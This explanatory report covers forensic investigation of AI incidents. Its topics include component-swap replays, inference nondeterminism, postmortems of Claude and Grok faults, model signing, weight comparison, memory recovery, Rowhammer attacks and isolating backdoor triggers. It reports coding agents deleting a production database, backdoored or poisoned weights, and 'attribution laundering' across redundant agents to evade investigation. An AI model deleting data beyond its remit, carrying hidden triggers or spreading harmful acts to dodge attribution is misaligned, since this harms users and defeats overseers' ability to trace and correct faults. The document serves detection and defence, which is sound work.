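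A rebuilt environment can differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states from simulated agent runs and restored them, using a fixed script in place of a model so that any difference had to come from the environment. The simulated tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshot left out the position of the random number generator. When the researchers restored that as well, all 24 states matched. Investigators should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not only with other replays. The final outcome was the same in every run, so we don't know how much such differences would matter with a real model.

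### Swapping one part at a time

Suppose the company builds four versions of its assistant, one for each pairing of suspect or known-good weights with suspect or known-good software. It replays the recorded request 1,000 times on each version and counts the leaks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Weights | Software | Leaks if the weights are at fault | Leaks if the fault needs both parts | Leaks if either part is enough |
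|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspect | suspect | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| suspect | known-good | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| known-good | suspect | 1 | 0 | 41 |
| known-good | known-good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counts of 40, 38, 1 and 0 show that the leak depends on the weights. Replacing the suspect weights cuts the count from 40 to 1 with the suspect software and from 38 to 0 with the known-good software. If the weights made no difference, the chance of at least 40 of the 41 leaks with the suspect software coming from the suspect weights would be less than one in 50 billion. Replacing only the software reduces the count from 40 to 38, which chance could easily explain, because two identical systems with this leak rate would typically differ by about seven.

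The single leak with known-good weights is harder to interpret, because an intact model might occasionally leak the key or the software might have a small fault. One leak in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 0.6%, so the company would have to examine that run individually.

Counts of 40, 0, 0 and 0 point to a combination of the weights and the software, with neither causing the leak alone. For example, the weights might contain a backdoor and the suspect agent program might put the trigger into the prompt, perhaps as part of a folder path. To measure this interaction, the company can calculate how much the suspect software adds to the count with the suspect weights, then subtract what it adds with known-good weights. This gives (40 − 38) − (1 − 0) = 1 for the weights fault and (40 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 40 for the combination. A result far from zero means that the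 effect of one part depends on the other. Replacing the software would stop this leak but leave the backdoor in place.

If either part alone can cause the incident, as with the two pages that carried the same injected line, the outcome changes only when investigators replace both parts. An attacker could arrange this. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, uses the term "attribution laundering" for spreading harmful acts across redundant agents so that removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome.

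If all four versions leak about 40 times, the cause is probably something they share, such as the retrieved page. However, an intact model or a faulty reference copy would give the same result.

Finding a reference for the weights can be difficult. The developer's original model might not leak, but only because it never had the company's fine-tuning and didn't learn to use the company's tools. A better reference would be a copy that the company fine-tuned before the suspect data arrived, or one that it retrains on data it has checked. Investigators have to swap the chat template together with the weights or test it separately. If the company runs a quantised model, it should quantise the reference in the same way, because some backdoors appear only after quantisation.

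A customer of a hosted model usually can't do any of this, because the provider controls the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that an investigator who has only logs and settings should replay inputs against whatever components they can reach. They treat forensic results as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct an incident without its logs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported agent incidents, each with a control that removed only the reported cause. In one incident, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The reported cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. When the researchers gave current models a project whose tests used the production database, the models wiped the data in about half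 of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the models wiped nothing in 15 sessions. This supports the reported cause, but tests with different models in a reconstructed project can't prove what happened in the original incident.

Wang and colleagues also ran a deliberately reckless script in each version, to confirm that the harm was possible with the blamed cause and impossible without it. The company should take the same precaution. It could make its assistant send a dummy file to the stand-in address and check that the monitor counts it as a leak. Without this check, a count of zero might only mean that the monitor was broken.

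### Why identical inputs give different outputs

The company needs so many replays because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Sampling is the most obvious reason, but outputs usually vary even when the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, is set to zero so that the engine always chooses the most probable token.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

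The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs on its chips add numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities the engine calculates for the company's request. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can decide which one the engine picks. An identical batch gives an identical result, so the hardware isn't behaving randomly, but the batch's size depends on how busy the server is, which the user doesn't control.

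A single different token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time and then again on a busy server. Each request's two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests almost nothing matched after that. In a coding agent, the first difference might be a different command, which would return a different result and change what the agent does for the rest of the session.

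Engineers can prevent this by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, however, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers, even after some optimisation. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, the server's total speed fell by 56%, because the slower method applied to all 11. Providers therefore have good reason to leave this mode off, and the model was probably running without it during the original incident.

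Fixing the batch size problem does not always make inference deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic if, with the model and deployment settings fixed, the same prompt and initial sampler state always produce the same scores for every possible next token, down to the last bit. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference engines. With Llama3.1-8B, most configurations passed. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test, including when the server split a prompt into chunks or reused stored calculations from an earlier request. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. A score mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text, and the researchers don't regard every mismatch as a bug.

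A common shortcut is to give a recorded answer back to the model as input and check how probable each token was. This processes the whole answer as existing text, whereas the original run generated it one token at a time, and an engine may do the arithmetic differently. In one of their tests, which used one of SGLang's deterministic configurations, the recomputed probabilities matched the originals in only 3 of 384 comparisons. A small disagreement is therefore weak evidence that someone altered the weights.

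Deterministic replay makes it much easier to compare two versions of a system, because any difference in the results must come from the part that was swapped. But turning it on also changes which programs the chips run, so it could remove a fault in the programs they normally use. The company should measure how often the leak occurs under its ordinary settings, and use deterministic mode for closer comparisons.

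### How many clean replays are enough?

If a leak occurs with probability *p* in each replay, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent replays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a leak with a 1% rate, 300 replays have about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). As a rule of thumb, *n* clean replays rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To rule out a leak that happens once in 10,000 requests, the company would need about 30,000 clean replays.

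Small tests give imprecise estimates. Wang and colleagues calculate that the true rate of harm could still be as high as 20% after 15 clean sessions and 11% after 30. The 15 clean control sessions in the Replit case were enough only because the harm occurred in about half of the other sessions.

The formula assumes that the replays are independent and that each one contains whatever set off the behaviour. If the leak depends on a trigger that is missing from the replays, its probability in them may be zero, and even a million clean replays would not rule out a backdoor. The trigger might be a folder name, the date, or a sentence from early in the session that the agent program had since replaced with a summary. Preserving the exact prompt is important because a faithful replay will contain any trigger that was in the text the model received, even if nobody knows what it is. A thousand tests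 with ordinary coding requests would probably miss it.

After the replays, investigators compare the results with the dates of changes. If the replays point to the weights but the leaks started before the company installed them, either the replays or the dates are wrong. Timing is less helpful when several changes overlap, as happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2025 and 2026.

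### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three accidental faults in the software that serves the models. The model weights were not the cause. But a damaged or backdoored model might have produced some of the same symptoms, because answers were usually good and occasionally very bad.

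The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread load between servers sent more requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

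At a rate of 0.8%, even 300 independent replays would have had a 9% chance of missing the fault. The replays might also not have been independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Someone who sent hundreds of test messages in one conversation might have been testing a single server. Anthropic corrected the routing rules on 4 September and finished the rollout two weeks later.

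The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The engine sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, or code contained obvious syntax errors. The same models ran without this corruption on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. That comparison is a ready-made component swap, with the same model running on different serving software, and it is evidence against a fault in the weights, which would otherwise have been reasonable to suspect. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September and says the corruption of Sonnet 4's answers ended the same day.

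The third fault was the hardest to find. Before choosing each token, the engine used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the engine sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the TPU's compiler that sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.

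The bug also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and turning on debugging tools to observe it could make it disappear. Engineers finally isolated it with a short piece of code that reproduced the error on a TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Everything else was the same, so the fault had to be in how the code ran on the TPU.

The strength of the evidence varied between models. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution. Even if Sonnet 4's answers then improved, that wouldn't show that the compiler had been at fault, because Anthropic was fixing the other two faults at around the same time.

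Anthropic's quality tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so engineers couldn't always examine the exchanges they needed. The compiler bug had the best independent check, because Anthropic shared the short program with the engineers who had developed the approximate method. Users could confirm that they had seen strange characters, but nobody outside Anthropic could verify the routing percentages, which come from its internal records.

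### Claude Code's three product changes in 2026

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave three causes, all in the product around the model. None was an attack, and the model's weights and the servers that run them were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium to make the program respond faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. Anthropic did not need an experiment to find this cause, because it knew it had changed the setting.

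On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change that was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had done things. Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An ordinary replay would also have missed the bug unless the investigator had recreated a session that had been idle for more than an hour.

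The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from it. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing a single line is a very small component swap, and small effects take many test tasks to detect. If the 3% was a fall from 70% of tasks solved to 67%, for example, engineers would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

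InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports on an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at AMD. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it straight away. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, presents an analysis with the same totals, which Claude produced from the session files. The number of files Claude read for each file it edited fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in March.

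The audit was good evidence that something had changed, but its explanation was probably wrong. It attributed the decline in quality to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, because the decline matched that change's rollout dates. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the change only affected the display. The reasoning had disappeared from the files the audit analysed, but the model was still producing it. By the audit's figures, the rollout started on 5 March and finished a week later. Anthropic had reduced the default effort on 4 March, so the dates alone could hardly show which change caused the decline.

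The comparison had other weaknesses. The audit estimated that reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, before any of the changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny linked this partly to the 9 February launch of Opus 4.6, a model that could decide how long to think. The audit's baseline for reasoning ended on 8 February, so it may have been comparing two different models. The workload had also grown, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March. Replaying some of the February tasks in March, with the new settings switched off one by one, would have been more informative than the much larger collection of logs.

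Anthropic's list of causes may also be incomplete. In another exchange, bcherny examined five sessions from one user and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the reduced default. The model had made things up on turns where it hadn't reasoned and answered correctly on turns where it had reasoned deeply. This pointed to the feature that lets the model decide how long to think, which was not one of the three causes in the postmortem. As a temporary fix, bcherny suggested turning the feature off, which was also a component swap that users could carry out themselves.

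Outsiders therefore had more to work with than in 2025: their own session files, several settings they could change, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to Claude Code by version and date. InfoQ says that the audit's symptoms closely match the three causes, but that the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained the instruction to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed it, and got better results by counteracting it. InfoQ considers this confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user's script counteracted five kinds of failure at once, and the account mentions no controlled comparison.

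### Grok's altered instructions

Some changes outside the weights are deliberate. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

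In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed a software update, which it described as independent of the underlying language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing the results, much as Anthropic would do the following year. On this account, the incident was an error and not sabotage.

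"Independent of the model" can only mean that nobody had changed the model. Another model might have ignored the same instructions, so the behaviour may have come from the combination of model and instructions. The published prompts showed outsiders that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if there was good evidence for them, and that it deleted the line after the posts caused an outcry. But outsiders couldn't confirm that the published prompt was the one in use. They also couldn't rule out that a new model had contributed, because Elon Musk had announced an improved version of Grok on 4 July. Testing the old and new models with both the old and new instructions would have answered the question, but only xAI had what it needed to run that test.

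### The alleged sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Users on Chinese social media alleged that the intern had exploited a weakness in how the team's software loaded saved models, in order to run code that disrupted colleagues' training runs. They put the damage at tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected.

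These are allegations, and a lawsuit doesn't prove them. ByteDance's public statement included no logs or code for outsiders to examine, and the details of the method come from anonymous posts.

If the posts are right, someone interfered with the training software, and the damage ended up in the weights. Swapping components in the finished system would show that the weights are faulty, but not how they became faulty. To find that out, investigators would have to repeat the training on clean machines with the same data and settings, starting from a copy of the model saved before the interference. Researchers might not think to do this, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and a sabotaged experiment can look like an idea that didn't work. Repeating a large training run can also cost as much as the original, so investigators may be able to afford one replay but not the thousands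 they would need to compare rates.

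## Was the model that ran the model that was approved?

Replaying an incident is informative only if investigators know which model they are replaying. The company with the leaked key might test the weights in its folder of approved models, even though its server was running different weights during the incident. Checking a file on disk is fairly easy. Checking the weights in a server's memory is harder, and checking a model that another firm runs is harder still.

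### Hashes and signatures

The company can start by computing the hash of each model file and comparing it with the hash it recorded when it approved the model. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace the model file can often replace a hash stored next to it. The publisher can guard against this by signing the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

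*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. An OMS signature covers a list of all the files in a model's bundle, each with its hash. The list can include the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so a chat template altered after signing would fail the check even if the weights were untouched. The format also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, so a valid signature means little until the company has confirmed whose key it is.

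Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signing models is the first of three maturity levels that the Coalition for Secure AI describes. At the second level, signatures also record how models derive from one another, and at the third, software checks signed statements about a model against an organisation's policies.

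Slow hashing is an obstacle to checking models more often. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors hash too slowly for models that can exceed a terabyte, especially as every conversion requires a new hash and signature. It proposes hashing on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The method hashes the model in pieces and combines the hashes in a tree, so after a change the computer only has to recalculate the affected branch.

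A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. If poisoned training data had already put a backdoor into the weights, the publisher would have signed the backdoor too. The signature also doesn't show that the server loaded that file. A hash mismatch doesn't necessarily mean tampering, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

### When the signed file isn't the one that runs

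Companies that run open models themselves often download a quantised copy made by a third party, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. A signature from the third party wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest third party could insert one before signing. To link the copy to the signed original, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same bytes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to find out how often this is possible. They looked for each one's original weights, quantisation recipe, any calibration data (statistics used to choose which weights to preserve most accurately) and details of the software environment. No repository recorded all of this. GGUF has no field for the compiler and its settings, so this result was almost inevitable, and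 it doesn't mean nobody could reproduce the files. In 148 repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were at least available.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. With only the information on the model pages, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files on standard PC processors. One was the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of some models. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

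If an investigator accepts a copy that is almost the same as the approved model, an attacker can hide changes among the small differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering could affect up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion, before their statistics could distinguish it from harmless rounding differences. The statistics did not detect a targeted edit to the embedding, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact reproduction. One compiler setting gave identical files on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default in llama.cpp, the program that most of these files are made for.

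Even exact reproduction can't expose a quantisation backdoor in the original weights, because an honest quantiser would produce the same malicious copy every time.

### Comparing the weights with a reference

If the hashes differ and the company has a trusted copy, it can subtract the trusted weights from the suspect model's weights. Let *W* be a weight matrix (a table of numbers) in the trusted model and *W*′ the same matrix in the suspect model. The difference Δ = *W*′ − *W* shows what changed, and comparing its size across layers shows which layers changed.

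Full fine-tuning usually makes small changes to almost every matrix, whereas a direct edit may change only one. Some editing methods add the product of a single column and a single row of numbers, Δ = *uv*ᵀ. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, such an edit can alter all 16.8 million entries, yet 8,192 numbers are enough to describe it. Investigators can detect such an edit by applying singular value decomposition to Δ, which breaks it into products of this kind and ranks them by size. The edit shows up as one large product and little else. Adapters also leave simple patterns, but usually in many layers at once, and there should be a training job to explain them.

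The pattern of differences between the weights that ran and the trusted copy is better evidence of how someone made a change than of what the change does. A backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data arises in the same training run as the legitimate changes, so it may not stand out, and a change to a single matrix may be an authorised correction. The company can find out whether that change matters by doing a component swap within the weights, restoring the matrix from the trusted copy and then replaying the leak.

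None of this works without a good baseline, because subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels out any backdoor that both contain. As with component swaps, the last copy saved before the suspected change is a better reference than the developer's original. A separately trained model is useless as a baseline even if it has the same architecture, because training from different random starting values produces unrelated weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list weight comparison among the methods available to investigators with full access, but caution that such methods are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

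### Finding out where a model came from

The company may not know which model to use as its baseline, because descriptions on model-sharing sites can be wrong or incomplete. To address this problem, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit in 2026, an open-source tool that estimates whether two models share an ancestor. It compares the weights directly, along with features that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as geometric relationships between token embeddings. It combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as evidence of a common origin.

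In Cisco's own test, the kit misclassified 4 of 111 pairs of models (3.6%). With so few pairs, the statistical range for the error rate is about 1% to 9%, and Cisco chose difficult cases, so the rate in ordinary use could be different. The errors all involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised derivative in the test. It also correctly separated models that shared an architecture but were trained separately, such as Llama 2 and an independent reproduction of it.

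To save time, the kit can classify two models as related because their architecture specifications are identical, without loading the weights. Investigators should still run the full comparison because, as Cisco notes, a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently.

A high score is evidence of ancestry, and a maliciously fine-tuned copy should also score high. The kit can therefore help the company choose a baseline or find other models descended from one the company no longer trusts, but it can't show that a model hasn't been tampered with.

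### The copy in memory

All these checks examine files, but a server runs a copy of the weights in memory. A bit flip or malicious program can change that copy without changing the file. Some models also keep learning after deployment, so the copy in memory may be the only current one.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) presents a tool called AiP that recovers such a model from images of a computer's main memory and GPU memory. AiP first searches the memory of the Python program running the model for the object that represents the whole model. It then follows the links from that object to each layer and looks for that layer's weight arrays, rejecting candidates with the wrong name or shape or with broken links. Finally, it builds an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and fills it with the recovered weights.

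The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, covering five kinds of small network in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common frameworks for building models. The largest had about 95 million weights. AiP recovered every weight, and the rebuilt models were as accurate as the originals on test data. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

They also simulated an investigation of a self-driving car by gradually poisoning two traffic-sign classifiers as they learned. A backdoor scanner with access to the recovered weights identified the affected class in every poisoned run, though it also raised a few false alarms about other classes. A scanner with access only to inputs and outputs missed the backdoor every time and took roughly 30 to 40 times as long. There are 32 detected backdoors in the paper's text but only 24 poisoned runs in its table.

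A series of memory images can also show when an attack began. In another experiment, the team took ten memory images, five minutes apart, of a model that was still learning, and began feeding it poisoned data partway through. In the first image after that, the trigger's success rate had jumped from almost zero to 97.9%. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 95.1% and 95.8% throughout, so routine monitoring would have missed the change.

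AiP recovers a model's numbers but not the code for its custom layers, and many models won't run without that code. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up tool, Zen, that also recovers the model's code from memory. Zen identifies the public model it was based on and adds the customised parts to a working copy. It got all 21 test models running again, including the language model Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. For 13 of them, exporting the recovered numbers in a standard format had not been enough.

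These results don't show that Zen could recover a large commercial model running across many chips. The test models ran on a machine with a single type of GPU, and the tool had only seven base models to choose from. For the Llama models, the researchers checked by hand that the output of 100 samples was reasonable text. This check shows that the recovered model works, but it would not reveal a few altered weights. Zen also assumes that nobody has tampered with the memory image and that the hardware doesn't encrypt its memory.

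Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering data from the memory of AI chips "largely aspirational" with current tools. The temporary calculations for a request are especially hard to recover because the chip may overwrite them almost immediately. Weights are easier because they normally stay in memory until the server restarts. If the server is still running, the company may not need to reconstruct them fully. It can load the approved file on a clean machine with the same software and compare the weights in the two machines' memory.

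### Deliberate bit flips and faulty hardware

If only a few bits differ between the two memories, the company has to work out whether an attacker flipped them. An attacker can do this with Rowhammer, which reads the same rows of memory cells so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The attack lets one user of a shared GPU alter another user's data, and the paper reports that it can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%.

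NVIDIA advised worried owners to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so the memory can repair small errors. In August 2026, University of Toronto researchers published GPUThor, an attack that works on four NVIDIA workstation cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to defeat this protection on NVIDIA GPUs.

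The attack causes detectable errors and resets, which helps investigators. CyberInsider reports that error correction detected 387 double-bit errors it couldn't repair. It also repaired two triple-bit errors incorrectly, corrupting the data without warning. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, the attack forced one card to reset about every two hours, and within a day the card marked itself as due for replacement.

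Ordinary errors are much rarer. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found an average of 4,114 hours between errors on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs in one research computing system. Only ten of the recorded errors were double-bit errors. The GPUThor tests used different cards, and the research system was probably not very busy, so the company should compare its GPU with similar cards under a similar load. Even so, hundreds of memory errors within a few days would be unusual enough to investigate. A failing card could be the cause, so the company should check whether the errors continue when nobody else is using the GPU.

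The positions of the flipped bits can also help investigators distinguish an attack from random faults. Rowhammer flips bits in memory rows close to the ones the attacker reads, so investigators can check whether another user's program had access to neighbouring memory at the time. They can also check which bits flipped within each weight. In a 16-bit weight, flipping the highest exponent bit does by far the most damage. If random faults were equally likely to hit any bit, the chance that five flips would all hit that bit would be (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million.

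That calculation is valid only if investigators look for every flipped bit. If they look only for the ones that caused trouble, they will find mostly high exponent bits even when the faults were random, because flips in the lowest bits rarely have a noticeable effect. Comparing the whole memory copy with the file avoids this bias. If the server has already restarted, the hardware error log may be all that remains, and it won't contain errors that the memory repaired incorrectly without detecting the mistake.

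### Testing a model through its interface

A customer of a hosted model can't access the model's file or memory, but can compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy. Because the answers vary randomly, the comparison has to test whether both sets come from the same distribution.

One suitable statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy. The investigator chooses a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the share of positions where they have the same token. The statistic is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the service, plus the average for pairs from the trusted copy, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each. If the distributions are the same, the statistic averages zero. The investigator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time to judge whether the original result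 is too large to be chance.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", and the trusted copy answers "yes" 50% of the time while a substituted model does so 60%. The average similarity is 0.50 within the trusted copy's answers, 0.52 within the substitute's, and 0.50 between the two. The statistic is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. With about 390 answers from each model, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting the substitution.

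A partial substitution is much harder to detect. If only 16% of requests reached the substitute, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, the difference would shrink from 10 percentage points to 1.6. The investigator would then need about 15,000 answers from each. Using many different prompts helps because the two models may differ a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

A positive result shows that the services behave differently, but not why. The provider may have quantised the model, changed the sampling settings or added a system prompt. A negative result can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the prompts. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and send those requests to the approved model, so the prompts should look like the customer's ordinary traffic.

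An investigator who has the approved weights can learn more from each answer by running it through the trusted copy and calculating how probable each token was. The investigator usually can't expect exact agreement, because different servers can round numbers differently. At temperature zero, a practical test would accept a token whose probability in the trusted copy was the highest or close to it, and flag one whose probability was far lower. With random sampling, the investigator can instead test whether improbable tokens appear about as often over many answers as the trusted copy predicts.

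As with quantised files, tolerating small differences can let small changes to the model go undetected. The deterministic engines that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025 and Qin and colleagues in 2026 allow a stricter test. If the provider and the investigator both use such an engine with identical settings, their results should match exactly, and any mismatch needs an explanation.

Providers of closed models don't release the weights, so outsiders can't run these stricter tests themselves. But they can send the same prompts every week and save the answers. After an incident, the saved answers would help them detect whether the service had changed since an earlier date, but not whether it was running the approved model to begin with.

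### What version attestation would have to prove

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators of hosted models lack a basic tool they call version attestation. This tool would provide a verifiable, dated link between something a system did and the model version, configuration, retrieved data and serving conditions that produced it. In their invented case of the financial assistant, the regulator has only transcripts and the version names the provider reported, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

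For the leaked key, an attestation would have to cover the exact prompt, the tool call, the time, and hashes of everything that shaped the output. That includes the weights the server had loaded, any adapter, the tokenizer and chat template, the sampling settings, the retrieved page, and the version of the inference engine. A model name in a log is not enough, because the provider can change what the name refers to.

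Parts of this exist. OMS signatures cover the published files. Liu and Tsai propose a signed record of the inputs to quantisation, including the software environment, so that others can repeat the quantisation. Sharif has drafted a specification for a chain of signed statements linking the training data to each output. He writes that no production system yet signs its outputs in a way that ties them to a specific model version. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force and has no official status as an internet standard.

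*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two of four vendors sign part of what their models produce. One of them, Anthropic, signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that it can check that Claude produced any block a customer sends back. But only the provider can make this check, so it doesn't give an outside investigator independent proof of which model ran.

Secure hardware could make the proof less dependent on the provider's word. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The signature would be just as valid for a poisoned model, but investigators would at least know which model to examine. Such hardware usually encrypts its memory or blocks outside access to it, so a company that adopted it probably couldn't use tools like AiP and Zen to check whether the weights had changed after loading.

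## Does the model hide a behaviour that only a trigger brings out?

Proving which model leaked the key would not show whether that model contains a backdoor. Someone who screens a model before release has to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or its effect, and cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. The company with the leaked key has a much easier search, because it has a recorded prompt that may contain the trigger and it knows what the model did.

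### Isolating the trigger

Investigators can shorten the prompt by repeated deletion, which programmers call delta debugging. Suppose the suspect weights leak the key in 4% of replays, as in the earlier example, and the trigger is one short phrase in a 16,000-token prompt. Investigators delete half of the prompt and replay the rest 150 times. If the leak still occurs, they discard the deleted half. If it doesn't, they put that half back, delete the other one and test again. At a 4% leak rate, there is only a 0.2% chance that 150 replays show no leak. Ten rounds cut the prompt to about 16 tokens and take at most 3,000 replays.

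Investigators with access to the weights can work faster by calculating how probable the recorded command is after each deletion from the prompt, without waiting for the model to produce it. But this only measures the exact wording of the command, and a shortened prompt might lead to a different command with the same effect.

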